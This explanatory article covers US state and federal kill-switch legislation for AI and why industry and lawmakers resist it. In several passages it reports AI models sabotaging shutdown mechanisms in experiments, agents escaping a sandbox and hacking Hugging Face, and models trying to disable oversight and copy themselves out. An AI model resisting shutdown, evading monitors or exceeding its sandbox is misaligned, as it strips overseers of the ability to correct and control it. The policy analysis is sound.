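# Why lawmakers and industry resist built-in disablement of AI systems

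## What built-in disablement is and who holds the switch

Built-in disablement is any means, designed into a product, of stopping it or limiting what it can do. A phone that its owner can lock remotely after a theft has it, as does an AI model that a government can order offline. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Within hours Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this outcome "a global kill switch" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The phone's owner makes the decision and lives with the result, whereas in Anthropic's case a government department made the decision, the company carried it out, and customers with no part in the dispute lost the service.

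"Kill switch" is the popular name for a feature that stops a product entirely, and the switch holder is the person or body able to trigger it. Machines have long had devices for stopping them, and in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Software and network connections have since made it possible for someone far away to stop a product years after its sale. Proposals for built-in disablement now cover AI models, the chips that run them, cars, tractors and household devices. Manufacturers, owners and legislators have opposed them, though these groups often disagree on other issues.

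### Capability, authority and disposition

Much of the argument about kill switches confuses the technical ability to stop a system (shutdown capability) with the legal power to order someone to stop it (shutdown authority). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, puts the two in separate subsections, so Congress could pass either without the other. One would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (the computation by which a trained model produces its output), end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The other would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a serious incident.

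The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but the legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that it leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. The June order to Anthropic had the opposite problem. The department asserted authority over one class of users, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published on openparliament.ca that an off-switch includes technical, institutional and legal capabilities, and that building one need not mean shutting down all AI development.

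Perez had two language models from rival companies code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was conceivable, the missing element depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it, while with vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly absent. The figures cover reported harms, not AI use in general, but they suggest that a law requiring only an off switch would miss a large share of the problem.

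With AI, it also matters whether the system itself accepts being stopped. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Unlike an escalator or a train, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through tools such as browsers and code, can actively work against the mechanism meant to stop it. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models, the most capable of their time, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those set-ups were contrived, and the rate of shutdown resistance was nearer 16% in a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios. Perez also describes an agent with the opposite fault. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges without checking the authority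 of the person giving the order, a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's.

### Four questions to ask of any switch

Designs differ first in who holds the switch. The holder may be the product's owner, its maker, a lender with a claim on it or a government, and in some designs an automatic rule takes the holder's place. Escalators are an extreme case because anyone nearby may press the stop button, but people may not press it even in an emergency. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. When there is only one holder, everyone else must rely on that holder's judgement and good faith.

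It also matters whether the switch acts remotely, automatically or both. Remote disablement needs a person at a distance and a network to carry the command. An automatic rule needs neither, so it can act faster and with less deliberation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has moved towards automation since its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and the staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. People still control the switch, but the default is now to stop the activity rather than let it continue. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

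Many designs are capability limits, which reduce a product's performance or block some uses without stopping it entirely. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, already had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider a graduated scale, from slowing a system's output, through disabling a single capability, to suspension and full shutdown, with the option of moving whatever depends on the system to a backup. Gradation has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release its operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in sequence.

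A product that loses contact with the switch holder can either keep working (fail on) or stop (fail off). A lost phone generally fails on, because a remote lock takes effect only when the phone next reaches a network. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for tracking and stopping the company's research workloads, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It fails off, because output also halts if Control Room itself goes down. A chip that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 would also fail off, since it would run only with a valid authorisation. Anyone who can cut the connection can keep a fail-on product running. Failing off prevents this, but it makes the authorising body a single point of failure, whose breakdown or compromise can idle the whole system.

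### Hosted models, open-weight models and chips

How hard it is to stop an AI model depends largely on where its weights are. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein explains that when a company hosts a model, the weights never leave its servers. Customers send requests over a network and receive the output. The company can therefore stop running the model, or leave it running and revoke access by cancelling accounts and keys. Any other firms that resell the model have to act too. Amazon's cloud unit reported in June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC.

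*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centres as relatively straightforward. Axios stressed that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Both can be true, because an operator's own software can reach every server the operator controls. Shutdown becomes difficult when an agent has gained a foothold on someone else's servers. Even then, the operator can still limit what the agent does, because a model only produces output. A separate program holds the passwords and digital keys to outside accounts and turns that output into action, so an operator who revokes the keys stops the action whatever the model produces. The software company Salesforce sells a product that works this way, Agent Kill Switch, which can block a single request, a session, one agent or an entire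 company account. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

None of this works on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. A host can stop serving such a model, but that ends only the host's own service. Once the weights are public, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone adopt it. Users can also remove safety tools that sit outside the model, such as input and output filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable safeguards. Open-weight models are a significant class of system, since the best of them trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.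 A shutdown duty on developers can at most govern the decision to publish the weights, not the copies already made, which is why some proposals turn to the hardware instead.

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. It depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls how it behaves. Makers change firmware through signed updates. The maker uses a secret key to create a digital signature for the new code, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the code if the check fails. Phones, cars and tractors commonly use the same method, which blocks unauthorized code but also lets whoever controls the secret key influence what a product does long after it is sold. A maker can use an update to limit or completely disable machines already in use, provided that the hardware supports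 it and the owner cannot decline the update.

### The objections, and the support

The same complaints recur across very different products:

- A government or company may use the switch arbitrarily or to punish an opponent, a worry that led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" even while supporting a government power to block dangerous models.
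- Outsiders who steal a key or find a flaw can use the mechanism too, so that it becomes a backdoor, a hidden or special means of access that bypasses a product's normal security.
- The switch may go off when nothing is wrong, and a sudden stop can itself do harm, as when an escalator halts under its riders.
- People and institutions that have come to depend on a product lose it through no fault of their own, a risk that the AI Kill Switch Act acknowledges by telling the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.
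- Buyers may take their money and trust to a supplier whose products nobody else can turn off.
- A person who has paid for a machine does not fully own it if the maker can still disable it.
- The switch may not work against those it is for, because a capable adversary, human or artificial, will find a way round it.

A critic can consistently argue that a switch would be abused and that it would be ineffective, even though the first objection assumes the switch works and the second assumes it does not. The same mechanism may fail against a skilled evader and work perfectly on an ordinary customer. Misuse by officials and theft of the key also have different remedies. A right of appeal can restrain an official who misuses a switch but does nothing about a stolen key, while better protection of the key does not restrain the official.

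Resistance is not uniform either. The AI Kill Switch Act's sponsors, California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, presented it in July 2026 as a safeguard against catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Within a week, the Washington Examiner published a rebuttal, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Companies are divided too, sometimes internally. OpenAI built Control Room for its own use, and Salesforce expects customers to pay for a switch. Anthropic complied with the June order but disputed its factual basis. Even so, the company accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded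 in technical facts". A firm that builds a switch for itself has few of the worries listed above, because it chooses when to use it. It starts to object when somebody else holds the switch or the rules for using it are unclear.

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume. As of October 2026, Congress had enacted no regime for stopping AI systems. The American states that had passed AI laws required reporting, assessment or disclosure, but gave no one the power to halt a system in operation.

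## California's shutdown clause and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote the bill, had spent months defending the shutdown clause, which critics called a kill switch and which changed considerably during that time. In 2026 Newsom asked for advice on how to require such a switch.

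### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, produced a new covered model if this further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year.

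Before training such a model, its developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, as well as the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, versions with modest fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. The bill didn't define "controlled" or "promptly", so a company could not tell from the text whether it had to stop a model within seconds, as OpenAI's Control Room now does, or within days.

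The clause required developers to be able to shut down their models, but no state official could order a shutdown. Each developer set its own conditions for shutting down and had to describe them in a written safety protocol. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, a first penalty could reach about $10 million. That penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that never built a way to shut down its model risked an injunction at most if no such harm or threat resulted. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year.

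A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This only partly addressed the worry about customers' dependence, because the developer had no duty to warn customers, arrange a backup or shut down in stages. A developer may not know that a hospital or a water company relies on its model through another firm's product. The requirement could also have worked against safety, since a company reluctant to switch off a profitable model could have cited the risk to infrastructure as a reason to keep it running.

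Operators of computing clusters had a parallel duty. The bill defined a cluster as a set of networked machines that could train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take between eleven and twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to collect identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The operator could therefore stop a system if its developer would not or could not. This duty was broader than the developer's in one way, because it covered every model that such a customer ran on the cluster, including models too small for the rest of the bill. Penalties for operators were much lighter, starting at $50,000.

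### From "all copies" to copies the developer controls

Wiener's first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dates from 7 February 2024. Its shutdown provisions differ from the final ones in scope and in what a court could do.

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that needed a switch | Covered models that the developer had not yet certified as lacking hazardous capabilities | All covered models |
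| What a full shutdown stopped | The model, "including all copies and derivative models", on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Training, and the model and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Critical infrastructure | No instruction about disruption | Developer had to take disruption into account |
| Cluster operators | Had to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency" | Had to be able to shut down resources a customer used to train or run models |
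| Courts | Could order a full shutdown, or deletion of the model and its weights | Could grant injunctions and other relief, with no mention of shutdown or deletion |

The words "a person" made the February definition ambiguous. They could be read as making each company responsible only for the machines within its own reach. But the bill defined a person as any individual, firm or non-governmental group, and did not say the person had to be the developer. A cautious lawyer could therefore conclude that a developer had to be able to stop copies on anybody's computer, which would have been impossible for an open-weight model. The final wording ruled out that reading by limiting the duty to what the developer controlled.

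The duty also came to cover more models. Under the February text, a developer that could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, with a margin for later modification, did not need a shutdown capability. Later drafts turned this into a "limited duty exemption", and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exemption's removal among the amendments proposed in committee. The final bill therefore required a shutdown capability for every covered model, even those their developers believed were harmless.

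### The open-source objection

OpenAI, Meta, Google and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, partly for "technically infeasible requirements", as Jackson reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025). Much of the opposition had little to do with the shutdown clause. OpenAI's letter to Wiener in August 2024 argued mainly that frontier AI was a matter for federal law and that the bill would push engineers and companies out of California. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thought lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, just as they regulate what people build with electric motors rather than the motors themselves. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, complained to Wiener that the bill dwelt on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected present harms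 such as deepfakes and discrimination. She and seven other California Democrats in the House then urged Newsom to veto it.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the shutdown clause directly in an essay for *Fortune* that August. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model that might later be shut down or deleted, and that this would devastate open-source development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had a related worry, that a developer who released a model openly would be held responsible for what strangers did with it.

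Wiener replied that the shutdown duty did not cover models outside the developer's control. Elon Musk backed the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom to criticise OpenAI's opposition to it, according to Jackson. Anthropic, which had received several of the amendments it asked for, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The text that the California Legislature passed supports Wiener on the shutdown requirement itself. Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open-weight covered model and runs it on its own servers. The laboratory is not a "developer", because it did not train the model. The company that published the weights is a developer but does not control this copy, so the text would not have required anyone to be able to shut it down. The same is true of a start-up that spends $2 million on fine-tuning. A company that passed both fine-tuning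 thresholds would have become a developer, but it would have had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled.

Few open-weight projects would have come near the bill's threshold for training compute. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama model of July 2024, less than half the threshold. Li's fear fits the February draft much better, since it mentioned "all copies" and let a court order the deletion of weights.

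The final bill still left two ways that someone other than the user might have stopped an open-weight model. If the user ran it on a very large rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have had a duty to be able to stop it, although cloud companies can generally cut off their customers anyway. The bill also did not define control, so a court might have had to decide whether a publisher that keeps the right to terminate a user's licence "controls" that user's copy. That reading seems strained, because ending a licence does not stop a computer, but a definition would have settled the question.

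The critics had a better case against SB 1047's liability rules. These were harder to attack in a newspaper essay than the kill switch, but they would have weighed more on a decision to release a model openly. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that its models and their derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, this duty also covered derivatives the developer did not control, so a company publishing weights had to consider what others could turn the model into. The bill narrowed this duty by excluding harms that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable, and by treating anyone who did expensive fine-tuning as a separate developer. Even so, a careful company might have decided not to publish its weights.

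The narrowing was also a loss for supporters, because the shutdown clause did not cover copies already in other hands. SB 1047 instead addressed those through assessment before release and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener's concession was reasonable, since developers could not shut down copies they didn't control, but it meant the clause applied mostly to models that companies could already turn off.

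### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August and the Senate accepted it the next day, both by roughly three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) accurately described the shutdown requirement as a duty to be able to turn off models that companies "directly control".

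In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. He wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems and their capabilities develop. The message does not mention the shutdown clause, open-source software or computing clusters, and none of its objections is an argument against being able to turn a model off. If anything, the point about small models implies that more developers should have to take precautions.

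Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that a California-only law might be justified. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful corporations and complained about the range of criticisms in the veto message, including that the bill did not go far enough. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The veto is poor evidence that a shutdown duty is politically impossible, because both chambers had voted for one by wide margins and Newsom gave other reasons for refusing, though industry pressure may well have influenced his decision.

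### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The next round of legislation did not include the shutdown duty. Newsom convened a group of experts that included Li, whose essay had attacked the kill switch. The group's June 2025 report favoured keeping whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, as Jackson noted.

In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53. It kept whistleblower protections and duties to report critical safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. A developer may describe in that framework how it would stop a model, but SB 53 does not require it to be able to stop one. In 2026 Newsom asked officials to consider amending state law to require a kill switch.

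New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models either. It requires large developers to have safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under both states' laws, officials should learn of an accident fairly quickly, but they cannot require companies to have a way of stopping one.

### Montana's right to compute

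Montana dropped its shutdown requirement before the bill became law. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which the Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January 2025, combined two seemingly conflicting ideas: a "right to compute", which limits the state's power to restrict private ownership and use of computing, and a shutdown requirement for AI in critical infrastructure.

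Under the original bill, anyone using an AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human operators "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and annually test a plan for running the facility without AI. The disruption requirement closely resembles the one in SB 1047 and uses the same phrase, "full shutdown", which the Montana bill did not define.

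Montana's version was better designed in some ways. It put the duty on the deployer, who controls the copy in use whether its weights are secret or public, and so avoided the open-source objection. A power company running a downloaded model can disconnect it from the grid without the publisher's help. The bill also addressed dependence on the AI system by requiring a tested fallback, while SB 1047 required developers only to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause.

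None of this survived. A Senate committee amendment, which the Montana Legislature lists as requested by Zolnikov himself, replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". According to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), the amended bill passed the Senate on 1 March and the House on 28 March, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April. The tracker still lists it as requiring shutdowns, which may explain why people sometimes say Montana has a kill switch law.

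The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead requires deployers to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised national or international framework. They must do so "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. Including a shutdown procedure is optional. The duty also covers fewer systems than before. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", and it excludes systems for narrow procedural tasks. The act does not define "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether software that balances the load on an electricity grid makes one.

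A less visible change to Montana's bill could matter more for future legislation. The act says that state restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. The original bill gave examples of interests that would qualify, and the first was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted version replaced that example with ensuring that a facility "develops a risk management policy". The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown order in court, but it would have to argue that ensuring shutdown is a compelling interest, which the original bill would have written into law.

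The right to compute restrains only state and local government, and it does not override federal law. It does not protect customers when a company cuts off their access or a manufacturer remotely disables a machine they own, because neither is a government action. A law can also include both a right to compute and a shutdown duty, as Zolnikov's first draft did.

### California returns to the kill switch

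By September 2026 Newsom had changed his position. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside companies, and that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public. On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. They had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it worked. SB 1047 had provided for annual compliance audits, but not for specific tests of the switch.

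The recommendations went further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, which left the decision to shut down a model with the developer, subject to the courts. They would require companies to develop independently verified shutdown protocols for their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The federal bill from Lieu and Moran would also give a public official the power to order a shutdown.

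Moving shutdown authority to the state makes the objection about arbitrary use much stronger than it was in 2024. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) described a power for state officials to halt systems "they deem dangerous". A month earlier, Frazier argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers calling for kill switches had left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lawmakers drafting any California statute will have to answer those questions and specify how a company can appeal. They will also have to decide again whether a developer's duty covers only the copies it controls.

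The plan is not yet law. Newsom has suggested a special legislative session on AI, but he leaves office in January 2027. Unless he calls the session soon, the next governor will decide what happens to the plan.

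## The kill switch bills in the US Congress in 2026

Members of Congress introduced two prominent kill switch bills in 2026, and neither has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also require a switch but would let the company decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky, another Republican, blocked the bill on the Senate floor.

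### Which companies the House bill covers

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers only companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one. It must offer that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

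The revenue condition leaves out a start-up with a powerful model and few customers, as well as a laboratory that keeps its only model for its own staff. But a cloud company that resells another developer's system could meet all three conditions even if it has never trained a model.

These figures are a starting point, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends networks and infrastructure. The factors the Secretary must consider include the burden on small businesses, the system's bearing on national security and how its developer makes the weights available.

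CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that CISA would have far too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. Both objections are reasonable, but they conflict, because that discretion would allow CISA to replace crude thresholds with better ones.

Lieu said in a CNBC interview in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out bringing them into an alert system later. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can freely change a downloaded model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill's text largely supports his reading, since someone who runs a downloaded copy would have no duties unless they also sold access to it on a very large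 scale. A company that earned $500 million from hosting an open-weight model would have to be able to stop its own service, but not copies run by others.

### What a covered company would have to do

The bill would require a company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. Either the company or the Secretary could identify what to suspend, and the grounds include a risk that someone will break the law or the product's terms of service. The bill does not mention training, so it is unclear whether shutting down a system includes halting a training run.

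The Secretary must consider requiring the graduated measures, which start with slowing a system down, but may decide not to. CISA would have 90 days to issue binding rules on shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the switch before they saw the standards.

The text does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency. CISA would verify compliance only after a company confirmed that it had carried out an order, which would be too late to prevent the harm caused by a faulty switch. Under another clause, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company whose switch failed in a crisis could escape any penalty by repairing it within that time. CISA could close part of this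 gap by requiring tests in its rules, and Congress could close the rest by limiting the clause to defects that a company finds before it needs the switch.

### When the government could order a shutdown

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
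- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of the triggers for a covered incident require no harm, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the bar as high, "at least on paper". That description does fit the triggers for deaths and economic damage. The examples of lost control include a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, and one that alters its operating rules or safety restrictions. If a coding agent edited a settings file to give itself wider permissions, and an engineer reversed the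 change a minute later, that would arguably be a covered incident, and the company would have 15 days to report it.

In another respect, the power is narrower than some supporters suggest. An order would require an incident to have already happened, although an act of concealment would be enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions credible risk only for the graduated measures that CISA might require of companies.

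Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself and no expiry date for the order, and it does not specify what a company must show before it can restart.

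A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider their own order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the request would count as refused if no answer came. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before its request was refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. The bill would give customers who lost the service no right to petition.

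Fines would run to $2 million a day for breaching the bill's general requirements and $20 million a day for breaching its rules on orders, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Either fine would exceed the roughly $1.4 million a day that the smallest covered company earns from the technology. The fines would deter larger companies less. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a system would lose more in sales by shutting it down completely than it would pay in fines for refusing. Such a company would probably care more about its reputation and the threat of a court order. If it refused an order, the Secretary could refer it to the Attorney General, who could sue.

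### The Hugging Face break-in

The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that two of its models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and broken into Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports OpenAI's explanation that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". In other words, OpenAI had told the models to hack and was measuring how well they did it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services and targeted a customer of another AI company.

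The sponsors presented their bill as an answer to this incident. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, but it is doubtful whether the break-in would be a covered incident, partly because the bill's definition of lost control refers to unintended goals, not unintended methods. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that the agent broke into Hugging Face to try to fulfil its task. OpenAI could argue that it had set the goal and that only the method was wrong. This argument is not very strong, because leaving a sandbox looks like the kind of breach of safety restrictions that the bill gives as an example.

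The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle, though its scope is unclear. CyberScoop argues that the exclusion removes from the bill "the exact scenarios that prompted lawmakers to address this issue". The bill defines red-teaming as structured adversarial testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the red-teaming ended when the models escaped to the open internet. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to controlled environments. A company could maintain that the whole run, including the escape, was part of a structured test.

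If that argument succeeded, OpenAI would have had no duty under the bill to report the break-in, and the Secretary could not have ordered it to stop the models. The duty to have a shutdown capability would still apply, because it does not depend on an incident, but it would have helped only if someone had known the models needed to be stopped. The bill does not require companies to monitor their systems, although it treats deceiving a monitor as an incident. According to Axios, OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, earlier detection would have done more good than a new legal power to order a shutdown.

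There is good reason to exclude testing, because researchers deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown or hide their abilities. If each time a model did so counted as a federal incident, companies would have a reason to test less. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that endorsed the bill, cited such tests, in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Congress could keep the protection for testing and still cover the July break-in by ending the exclusion whenever a system affects computers or people outside the test.

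The sponsors' other example, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, fits the bill's triggers no better. The order arose because users could bypass a model's safeguards, not because a model had escaped control.

### Kennedy's bill in the Senate

Kennedy's simpler proposal would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The developer, not the federal government, would have been responsible for using it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He argued that, in the worst case, this could put a model beyond effective human control. He presented the switch as a way to balance innovation and public safety, and admitted that he did not have all the answers.

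On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual stages. A single objection defeats such a request, as News Facts Network's *Rand Paul Blocks Kennedy’s AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill in Senate* (2026) explains, but the bill can still go through committee in the normal way. The Senate never voted on the bill, although headlines said it had blocked it, so the episode shows only the opinion of the one senator who objected.

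Paul objected that the requirement was too broad and the process too fast. He thought an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical applications, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" for the Senate to regulate a whole industry in a single day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

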